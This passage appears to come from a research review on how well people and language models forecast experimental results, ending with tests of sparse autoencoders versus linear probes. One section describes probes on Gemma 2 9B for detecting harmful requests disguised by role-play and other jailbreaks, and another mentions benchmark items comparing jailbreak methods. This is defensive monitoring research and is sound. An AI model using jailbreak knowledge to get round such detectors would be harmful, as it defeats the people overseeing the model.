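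Forecasters did much worse in a large experiment on exercise. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) introduced the megastudy, which compares many treatments on the same population and the same outcome. Thirty scientists, working in small teams, designed 54 four-week digital programmes to get people to the gym, and the researchers tested them on 61,293 members of an American fitness chain. 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The most successful offered a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Impartial judges' forecasts failed to predict which programmes would work best.

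Academics could predict key-pressing when judges could not predict gym visits, and one likely reason is that the gym programmes were too similar. Scientists had designed all 54 because they thought they might work, and had presumably dropped their weaker ideas. The judges had to find the best of the ideas that remained, which is harder than telling good ideas from bad ones. The treatments in the key-pressing experiment ranged from cash to mere comparison with others, and economists have studied most of them for decades.

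Noise probably lowered the forecasters' scores too. An even split would put only about 1,100 members in each gym programme, so some of the measured differences are due to chance, which nobody can forecast. If chance accounts for half of the variance in measured effects, even someone who knew every true effect would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$ with the results. A poor score can therefore be partly due to noise in the experiment. The gym result is still a warning to anyone choosing from a shortlist, because shortlists usually contain options that experts already like.

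### Which experts to ask

DellaVigna and Pope found no correlation between academics' accuracy in forecasting the key-pressing experiment and their citations, academic rank, field or experience with that type of experiment. Academics as a group came closer to the results than non-experts, but they were no better at putting the treatments in order, and the order matters most to someone deciding which treatment to fund.

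The platform's larger record is similar. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's own field did not increase accuracy. Past performance was a better guide than credentials, since people who forecast one study well tended to do well on others, and the researchers could identify "superforecasters" who were unusually accurate across studies. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters was also more accurate than the others, but repeat forecasters in general were not, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the panel's accuracy.

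In cancer research, specialists may even have done worse on subjects close to their own. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 experts and 58 trainees about the five repeated mouse experiments mentioned earlier, in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* Although the survey covers replications rather than new experiments, it has unusually detailed evidence on expertise. On average, experts gave a 75% chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect, and a 50% chance that it would find one as large as the original. No repeat met either criterion.

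The experts' mean Brier score was 0.55 for significance, far worse than always forecasting 50%, and 0.26 for effect size. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50%, only 20% of their significance forecasts were on the right side of 50%. On the studies that trainees also assessed, experts were right 30% of the time and trainees 24%.

The researchers had found many of the experts through citations or searches for similar articles, so they knew whose work was close to which experiment. Experts scored 0.61 for significance on the experiments close to their own work and 0.52 on the others, a difference that could just about be due to chance. Experts with a higher h-index also tended to do better, but the correlation between h-index and Brier score was weak, at −0.15. (Someone with an h-index of 20 has published 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

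None of the five experiments succeeded, however, so the most pessimistic forecasters scored best, and the survey could not test whether anyone could tell sound findings from unsound ones. Senior researchers gave lower forecasts, which may reflect better judgement or only more experience of disappointment, and they would have scored worst if all five had succeeded. Some of the repeats may also have failed for reasons largely unrelated to the original findings. Critics argued that rigid protocols kept the teams from adjusting when problems arose, and reviewers judged two of the repeats uninterpretable.

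A research leader would do better to ask how someone's earlier forecasts turned out than how sure they are about this one, because confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy. The more confident cancer experts were less accurate, and DellaVigna and Vivalt found the same among the platform's forecasters. But the neuroscientists in a different kind of test, described below, were more often right when they felt sure, perhaps because they chose between two written answers and could sometimes see that one was wrong. Someone who must put a number on an unseen result has no wrong answer to rule out in this way.

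### Forecasts of one's own project

*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) tested how well lead investigators, who usually know their projects best, predict the results of their own trials. The researchers emailed 4,443 lead investigators within about six and a half months of their trials' registration, and 740 replied. Each estimated the probability that the trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome, that it would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would finish by the date in the registry.

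Once the results were available, the researchers compared the investigators' Brier scores with the scores from always predicting the historical base rate. The base rates were 48% for a significant benefit, 54% for full recruitment and 27% for finishing on time.

| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | Happened | Investigators' Brier score | Brier score of the base rate | Investigators' AUC |
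|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three events and worst about the schedule. Among trials whose investigators thought finishing on time more likely than not, 86% finished late. Psychologists call this tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take the planning fallacy. Someone who knew nothing about a trial except how often trials finish on time would have made a far better forecast than the person in charge of it. (The comparison flatters the base rate a little for recruitment and timing, because the researchers calculated it from trials of the same years.)

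The scientific forecasts were better than their Brier score of 0.25 suggests. They distinguished successes from failures with an AUC of 0.76, about the same as outside forecasters achieved for replications in SCORE. But they were 16 points too high on average, and subtracting 16 points from each would have improved the Brier score to about 0.22. As with the replication markets, nobody could have known the exact correction beforehand, but a research director could record how far a group's forecasts exceed its results and adjust the next ones. This would help much less with forecasts of schedules, because investigators were barely better than chance at predicting which of their trials would be late (AUC 0.55).

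Many of the forecasts were too extreme. Statisticians often plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of the size they hope for, so the trial would fail one time in five even if the treatment worked that well. Yet 22% of investigators gave their own trial at least a 90% chance of success.

These investigators may not have given their honest best estimates. Nobody paid them for accuracy, the survey took less than five minutes, and some may have felt that a lead investigator ought to sound hopeful. Nearly all of their answers were multiples of five, which may reflect little effort. Only 17% of those invited replied, though they were similar in most respects to those who didn't. Trials with good results probably report sooner, so the 104 trials with a known main outcome may include too many successes, which would have made the investigators look more realistic than they were.

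Investigators were clearly too optimistic about their own trials. We don't know whether outsiders would have been less optimistic, because nobody asked them to forecast the same trials. Benjamin and colleagues mention an earlier study of three neurology trials in which the co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. The platform's forecasters also overestimated effects, and they were mostly judging other people's studies. So a large part of the optimism seems to be about research in general. Using a base rate corrects this optimism no matter who makes the forecast, but an outside reviewer may correct less of it than one would hope, at least for scientific results.

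### Language models as forecasters

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models the same test, BrainBench. They took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different result. They might change "decreases" to "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions, but they kept the background and methods the same. The task was to pick the real abstract, so guessing would be right half the time.

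The 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time, while the 15 language models averaged 81.4% and all beat the human average. Expertise made little difference here either, as accuracy rose to only 66.2% when the researchers kept only the answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item. The neuroscientists had an average of ten years' experience, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*.

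The researchers did not ask the models which abstract was real. They measured how surprising each version was to the model, using a quantity called perplexity. A language model reads a text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each one a probability based on those before it. For a text of $t$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_t$, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right).$$

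A model that gave every token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. The researchers treated the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, and the gap between the two perplexities as its confidence. The choice was right more often when the gap was larger.

BrainBench test-takers knew that one of two versions of a result was correct and only had to recognise it, which is not quite forecasting. Someone forecasting a new experiment must allow for many outcomes, including no effect. A journal had also already accepted the papers used in the test, so it leaves out most unsuccessful experiments.

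The rest of the abstract may also reveal the answer. Researchers write the opening sentences after they know the result, and may choose background facts that lead up to it. Luo and colleagues found that models did much worse when given only the altered passages, and took this as evidence that models combine the result with information about background and methods. That may be right, but removing the opening sentences would also lower accuracy if they contained hints. A stricter test would use study plans written before the data were collected.

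Memorisation is a less likely explanation. The researchers looked for signs that the models had stored the abstracts word for word and found none. They also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items, and it still beat the human experts. People and models saw the same abstracts, including the hints, so the models did get more out of the same text. The difficulty of items for people and for models had a correlation of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. When predictions are averaged, adding a person to a group of models should therefore help more than adding another model.

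*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real forecasting. The researchers collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to answer as a person of a given background would after reading the experiment's materials. They repeated this for many simulated people in each condition and used the difference between the average answers in two conditions as the predicted effect.

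The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 with the real results in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work that used a slightly different set of effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so it cannot be due only to GPT-4 remembering experiments it might have read about during training.

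Like human forecasters, GPT-4 predicted effects that were too large, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study. This doesn't lower the correlation, so a researcher could still use the predictions to choose which of several messages to test. But using them to decide how many people to recruit would make the experiment too small, as described earlier. Halving every prediction would help if the factor of two also held for new studies, which a researcher would have to check against past results from the same field.

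The model is much cheaper to use, since a team can simulate thousands of answers without recruiting anyone. Researchers have also used language models to predict the results of field experiments, which take place in everyday settings such as shops or schools. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, though how good that is depends on the base rate.

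Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the results than they had for the survey experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. Megastudies were thus harder for both people and models to predict, as one would expect if the treatments in a megastudy are often too similar, or the measurements too noisy, for anyone to rank them well. According to Bickley, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts gave better results than using either alone. A team with a shortlist of experiments could sensibly average forecasts from several people and a model, shrink the predicted effects, and test more than one of the leading candidates.

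## Predicting machine-learning results

Predicting whether a sparse autoencoder will beat a linear probe at detecting harmful requests means predicting which of two methods will score higher on the same data. Several groups have tested how well people and language models make such predictions about ordinary machine-learning methods. Of the tasks measured so far, this is the closest to judging an interpretability method, although the tests cover single experiments rather than research agendas.

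### Which of two ideas wins?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 1,585 questions. Each question describes a research goal, a set of benchmarks (standard tests that give a method a numerical score) and two ideas for reaching the goal. For example, a question might describe two methods of jailbreaking, or getting a language model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. The correct answer is the idea that scored higher on more of the benchmarks. Both ideas are real, whereas in BrainBench one of the two abstracts contained an altered result.

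A language model extracted the ideas and scores from conference papers, and 16 students checked them against the originals. The researchers compared only ideas from the same paper, since different papers may use different settings. They dropped ties and kept all results out of the descriptions of the ideas. They were using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024, and at least one idea in every pair came out after that.

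To compare the model with people, the researchers took 45 pairs on five subjects in language processing, such as reasoning and alignment, and recruited 25 experts, five for each subject. The majority of the five picked the winner in 22 pairs (48.9%), about what guessing would achieve. The researchers' system, which combined a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on 6,000 earlier pairs with a program that searched for related papers, picked the winner in 29 (64.4%).

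Neither figure is precise. The experts' true accuracy on pairs like these could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%, and coin flips would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time. The seven-pair gap between the experts and the system could also be luck. But the test makes it very unlikely that a panel of five experts working under these conditions can pick the winner 75% or 80% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also give a more generous human figure of 60%, which counts only the best expert on each subject. However, they chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people each guessed on nine pairs by flipping a coin, the best of them would get about 69% right on average, so a score of 60% is no evidence that some of the experts were good at predicting results.

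The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. An expert's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time, but five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's answer counts toward the majority. This helps explain why pooling the experts' answers did not make up for their individual errors. If each expert had been right 60% of the time and their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right 68% of the time.

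### What held the experts back

The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. They received $50 for finishing the questions on their subject, whether or not their answers were right. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or the pay, so they couldn't measure how much either mattered. Time probably mattered, because nobody reads several papers in nine minutes and information from the full papers appears to help. In a trial on 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 without the extra training was right on 39% when its search program supplied the abstracts of related papers, and on 53% when the program summarised the full papers.

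Many of the experts were also judging work somewhat outside their speciality. About two thirds had published on the subject, and the rest had only read about it. The subjects were broad, so an expert on one kind of alignment method may have had to judge another kind. Results on expertise in other sciences suggest that specialists would have been only slightly more accurate.

The pairs were hard to judge. An idea that narrowly won two of three benchmarks counted as the winner, just like one that easily won all three. Both ideas in each pair had also been good enough to appear in a published comparison, so the experts, like the judges of the gym programmes, were ranking options that had already been screened. The system was right on 77% of the full test but only 64% of these 45 pairs, which suggests that they were harder than average.

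The experts often picked the wrong idea in pairs where the more mathematically complex one lost. Interpretability researchers may be prone to the same mistake, since their methods often have to beat a baseline as simple as a linear probe or a reworded prompt.

### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed research ideas from proposal to result in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by researchers and others by a language model. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. Other experts then rated the finished papers from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas had come from.

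| | Rating before | Rating after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, 19 human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| Effectiveness, 24 model-written ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| Overall quality, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |
| Overall quality, model-written ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

The early ratings barely distinguished ideas that did well from ideas that did badly, with correlations all close to zero. The model-written ideas that had excited reviewers most even tended to excite them less afterwards (a correlation of −0.32).

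These correlations are imprecise because there were so few ideas. Most of the correlations are compatible with a true value of nearly 0.5. Reviewers also disagree with one another, and averaging four or five ratings does not remove all of that noise. The evidence that raters misjudged the model-written ideas is much stronger. Before the experiments, they expected these ideas to be more effective than the human ones by more than a point. Afterwards, the model-written ideas scored lower, though that difference could be due to chance.

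Reviewers' comments suggest how this happened. Many reviewers had assumed that an idea would work when they rated it. One wrote that an idea's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out" but had to score it anyway. Few looked closely at the experimental design or the choice of baselines, which reviewers of the finished papers discussed much more. Six model-written proposals had also gained from including costly studies with human judges, which the researchers who carried out the proposals replaced with automatic scoring. Removing those six did not change the conclusions.

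The final ratings also give a rough base rate for the success of new prompting methods. On the effectiveness scale, 3 meant mostly level with the baselines and 5 meant mixed results, so the average idea in either group did not clearly beat existing methods. A forecast of little or no improvement would usually have been right.

Language models that review proposals make a similar mistake. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and asked 12 models to judge whether the methods were sound. The models were too optimistic compared with the conference's reviewers. (This is a test of predicting reviewers' opinions, not experimental results.)

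### Learning from thousands of past results

Wen and colleagues' system did well because it was trained on past results. GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of the full test without this training and 77% with it. The 52% is somewhat better than guessing, although the researchers describe it as no better. They showed the model each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and counted it as right only if it picked the winner both times. Under this rule, flipping a coin each time would score 25%, and always picking the first idea would score zero. The experts were scored less strictly because they answered each pair only once, so guessing would have scored 50%.

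Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (May 2026) showed in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a much smaller model can learn the task. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on one benchmark, and used the strict rule for scoring. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), was right on 20% of 869 test pairs before training and 77% after. GPT-5, a far larger OpenAI model without special training, reached 61%. The choice of small model also mattered, since Llama 3.1, with about as many parameters, reached only 56.5% after the same training.

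The researchers grouped the pairs by the gap between the two scores, in standard deviations of all scores on that leaderboard, and left out near ties. The trained Qwen model was right on 71% of pairs about one standard deviation apart and roughly 85% of those two or three apart. GPT-5 did no better on the wide gaps than on the narrow ones. Close scores therefore account for some of the difficulty but not all of it, because a strong general model could miss the winner even when the gap was wide.

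Some of the trained models' success may come from shortcuts. Leaderboard scores tend to rise over the years, so the newer idea is often the better one. Mule and colleagues removed dates from the descriptions, but most of their trained models still favoured newer ideas when the age gap was widest. One version, trained to explain its answers, came to justify many of them by describing an idea as "more recent". Wen and colleagues tested their system for 289 possible shortcuts, such as a preference for ideas tailored to one task. Its accuracy averaged 81% when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser, so the system relied partly on such features.

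Performance also fell on unfamiliar material. Mule and colleagues' main test used new ideas from the same leaderboards and years as the training pairs. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 77% to 46%, about the same as GPT-5's. These pairs came from recent papers and included near ties, so the change of field may not be the only cause. On 1,750 pairs from a version of Wen and colleagues' test set, the best of the small models reached 67%, against 77% for the system Wen and colleagues trained for that test.

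Unpublished ideas are the hardest case for any such model, because journals and conferences filter out most failures. Wen and colleagues asked their system whether each of 33 prompting ideas, taken from the study that carried out unpublished proposals, would beat its baseline. It was right on 21 (64%). This is weak evidence of skill, because random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and always giving the more common answer may have scored higher than 50%.

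A model that judged interpretability methods this way would probably need thousands of comparisons with known winners, ideally from interpretability research. Until someone collects them, the untrained experts and models are the better guide to what to expect.

### How large will the change be?

Besides predicting which method will win, a research leader needs to judge whether the improvement will be worth the work. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (October 2026) therefore asked for numerical predictions. They reported results on eight past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. They started from a program with a middling score and had language models propose and implement changes. One model suggested averaging the program's predictions with those of a second classifier,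 which cut its error measure from 0.432 to 0.361.

This gave 288 ideas, of which 269 had usable results. Five leading models predicted the new score from the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact code change. To combine results from the eight contests, the researchers measured each score change in standard deviations of the score changes on the same task.

| Model | Right direction | $R^2$ | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
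|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

$R^2$ is the share of variance in outcomes that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best of the five models, predicted the right direction for 82% of ideas, but its predictions explained only half the variance. Bansal and colleagues also use $R^2$ to derive the gain a team can expect from running the idea a model ranks highest.

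They conclude that all five models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But someone deciding what to run knows the prediction and not the outcome, and from that side the error reverses. Let $p$ be the predicted change and $a$ the actual one. Bansal and colleagues' line has the slope $\beta=\operatorname{cov}(p,a)/\operatorname{var}(a)$. The line that gives the expected outcome for a known prediction has the slope

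$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(p,a)}{\operatorname{var}(p)}=\frac{R^2}{\beta}.$$

For Opus 5.5 this is $0.49/0.61\approx 0.80$, so when it predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. The last column of the table gives this ratio for each model. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a ratio of 1 and a $\beta$ equal to $R^2$, which is below 1 unless the forecaster foresees everything, so a low $\beta$ is not in itself a fault. All five models' predictions were somewhat too large, as were the forecasts of social-science experiments, so a team using the models' predictions should shrink them.

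The 82% may overstate how well a model would do on a team's real shortlist, where every idea is meant to help. The researchers asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it, using plausible changes in both cases. Many ideas had the opposite effect from the one intended, but a model that could recognise the intention would still have had a useful hint. On the other hand, many of the measured changes were so small that their direction may have been an accident of how the data were split, and every model did better when the researchers left those out.

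Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. High accuracy on one task is therefore a poor guarantee of high accuracy on another, even when both are ordinary contests with a clear score.

The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas. Bansal and colleagues did not ask any people to make the predictions, so their study can't show whether an experienced engineer would have beaten 82% or done as badly as the experts who judged pairs of ideas.

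### Forecasting a run that has already started

Sometimes a team can start an experiment and decide later whether to finish it. In November 2026, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* by Zhao, Li and colleagues tested how well the end of a training run can be predicted from its beginning, using 682 real runs. A forecaster saw the first 20% of each run's progress curve, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicted the rest of the curve.

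Their skill score compares a forecast with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the last observed value will not change:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of repeating the last value}} .$$

If repeating the last value is wrong by 0.10 on average and a forecast by 0.04, the skill is 0.6. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the simple rule scores 0. (For many runs, the researchers average the error ratios geometrically.)

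On smooth curves, which show a model's error falling as it trains, the best language model had a skill of 0.66, and the best curve-fitting program, which used only the numbers, had 0.62. The language models' wider knowledge added little because the curve's direction was already clear. It helped much more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards and progress is erratic. There, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13. Every method lost most of its skill on runs that members of the public had uploaded with sparse records.

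None of the methods could reliably predict which runs would eventually fail. This is a problem for anyone who plans to fund several projects and stop the bad ones early, because a project can seem to be going well for some time before it fails. But telling forecasters what will happen later in a run can help. In one set of runs, a change to the code took effect only after the part that forecasters saw. Two language models that read a description of the change correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in it, while picking whichever run was ahead at the time was right for 46% of pairs. Showing a model the records of related runs also reduced its error on smooth curves by 39%.

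Experience with the same task can help even more. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the records of nearly 500,000 programs written for 17 machine-learning tasks. The model then predicted what new programs would print when run, including any errors, and matched the real output for 78% of them. The best of the larger models without this training matched it for 41%. But the new programs were for the same 17 tasks, so the result is little evidence that the model would do as well on a problem nobody has tried before.

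### Choosing the experiments

A good forecaster should need fewer experiments to reach a result. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn measured this directly in *TasteVal*, comparing language models with people. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and their test covers the last two.

The test has eight unpublished tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI program, the same for everyone, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. This is meant to stop good programmers from gaining an advantage. The Researcher then chooses the next experiment, and the process repeats for up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 AI chip or 120 hours of elapsed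 time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid for 4 to 16 hours of reading about the field before starting. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline. These conditions were much more favourable to people than nine minutes per question for a flat fee.

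The main score is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing two Researchers need to reach the same result. Suppose a model takes 20 hours to reach the expert's final score after 40 hours. The model's multiplier is $40/20=2$. If the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the expert passed the model's 40-hour score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is $10/40=0.25$.

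Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

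The range is wide mainly because the models' advantage varied widely between tasks. The 2.3 is more impressive because the comparison uses the best human attempt rather than an average expert's. However, the tasks suit fast trial and error, because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and contains little noise.

People still handled noise better than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied when nothing important changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Measuring noise matters in interpretability too, because a method's small advantage over a baseline on one dataset may disappear on a second run.

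The models also did better with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks and gave only a general description of what they would measure, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the human attempts used for comparison had all had the scoring rule. Still, interpretability researchers usually have no agreed score for whether an explanation is right, so the lower figure may be closer to what they could expect from a model.

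TasteVal separately tests how well models can predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The models saw a description of each experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same attempt and their scores. The researchers divided each model's error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, and even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21 because of chance variation in training and scoring. The best models have closed about half of that gap. No humans took this test, so it doesn't show how well the 24 experts could have predicted the same scores. The experts may have done well in the main test as much by reacting well to surprises as by foreseeing them.

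TasteVal also doesn't measure how well anyone picks a problem, since every Researcher receives the same one. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their trend will overstate progress if models are improving more slowly at choosing problems than at designing experiments. Choosing a research agenda depends heavily on the ability to pick problems.

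## What tests of interpretability methods found

An early test of saliency maps showed that an interpretability method can look convincing without explaining what a network has learned. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that mattered most to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. A map that explains what the network learned should change drastically after this. Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly, did change. Maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed, and they resembled the output of a program that only traces edges. People had trusted these maps because they outlined the right object,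 which an edge-tracing program can also do.

Barez and colleagues liken this dispute to later debates about whether attention weights, which control how strongly a language model draws on each earlier word, explain the model's answers. Similar doubts arose about sparse autoencoders after much of the field had worked on them for years.

### Why researchers bet on sparse autoencoders

Researchers developed SAEs because a simpler idea, reading a network one neuron at a time, seemed to fail. A neuron is a small computing unit that outputs a single number. Anthropic argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

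The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. In symbols, the activations $h$ are a sum

$$h=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j ,$$

where the $f_j$ are the directions, $m$ is much larger than the number of entries in $h$, and most of the $a_j$ are zero for any one text. If this is right, an SAE that reconstructs $h$ from a few dictionary items might find the directions $f_j$ themselves.

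Early results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were encouraging. SAEs trained on a tiny language model in 2023 had features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers, and by 2024 researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team later described very ambitious early hopes that SAEs would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent each concept crisply, and ideally break a model's activations down completely. Some supporters wanted to use such a breakdown for "enumerative safety", a plan to check everything a model represents for danger.

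Nobody had a list of a real model's true concepts, so researchers could not check directly whether SAEs had found them. Instead, they measured how well SAEs reconstructed activations and how easily people or language models could describe the features they learned.

### Harmful requests under new jailbreaks

The DeepMind team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on a downstream task, detecting harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks that the detector had not seen in training. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already enable something useful that other methods could not easily do.

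The team thought SAE probes might beat ordinary linear probes at this task on unfamiliar kinds of examples. An ordinary linear probe uses all of a model's activations, so it can pick up patterns that just happen to accompany harmful requests in the training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features has less opportunity to do this. The team did not expect SAE probes to win on familiar kinds of examples, where a probe fitted directly to the activations has the advantage.

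The team trained its probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, using 4,046 requests. Some of the harmful requests included one of four jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a role. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked, for example, only how many words it had. The final test used another 3,850 requests from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless instructions, one of which asked for synonyms.

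On these unfamiliar requests, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.999, so it ranked almost every harmful request above almost every harmless one. Probes that used the single best SAE item did worse. Contrary to the team's prediction, probes that used five or more items lost more accuracy on the unfamiliar requests than the linear probe did, though they were nearly perfect on familiar ones.

The SAEs' training data had not included the model's own side of conversations, so the team checked whether this had put them at a disadvantage by training them further on conversations. This helped but did not close the gap. One cause was that SAEs lose information. A linear probe fitted to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar requests but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones.

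The researchers were surprised that SAEs lost and that linear probes did so well on a task that had seemed complex. The linear probes' success meant that developers could monitor models for harmful requests with little compute, but it also limited what the test could show. The baseline scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could at best have tied. A team member said that a close second would have been good enough, but that the size of the gap was a bad sign.

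The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of the SAE features that best separated the two groups of training requests seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless group contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and similar clues before the main comparison, which helped the linear probe too. It might have generalised less well otherwise.

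### Probing, steering and unlearning

At about the same time, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 datasets with yes-or-no answers in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* One task was to identify whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and another was to identify whether a name belonged to a basketball player. They expected SAE probes to help where ordinary probes struggle, so they tried four difficult conditions: very few training examples, very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, wrong labels, and test data from a different source than the training data.

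The researchers tested what SAEs would add for someone who already had the standard tools. For each dataset, they picked the best of five ordinary methods using validation data separate from the final test data. Then they added SAE probes to the options and picked again. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them gave no consistent improvement in any of the four conditions. Newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better, but they were not significantly better at the task.

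In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, lead researchers Kantamneni and Engels describe how their early successes disappeared. Most of their probes used only the activations at the last word of a text. When they let SAE probes use the whole text, SAEs won in 19.6% of cases, up from 2.2%. That fell to 8.7% when they built a baseline that could also use the whole text. SAEs also seemed to win on datasets with many wrong labels, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers stopped using test scores to choose each side's best method. They had wanted SAEs to win, but they kept finding that a stronger baseline removed most or all of the advantage.

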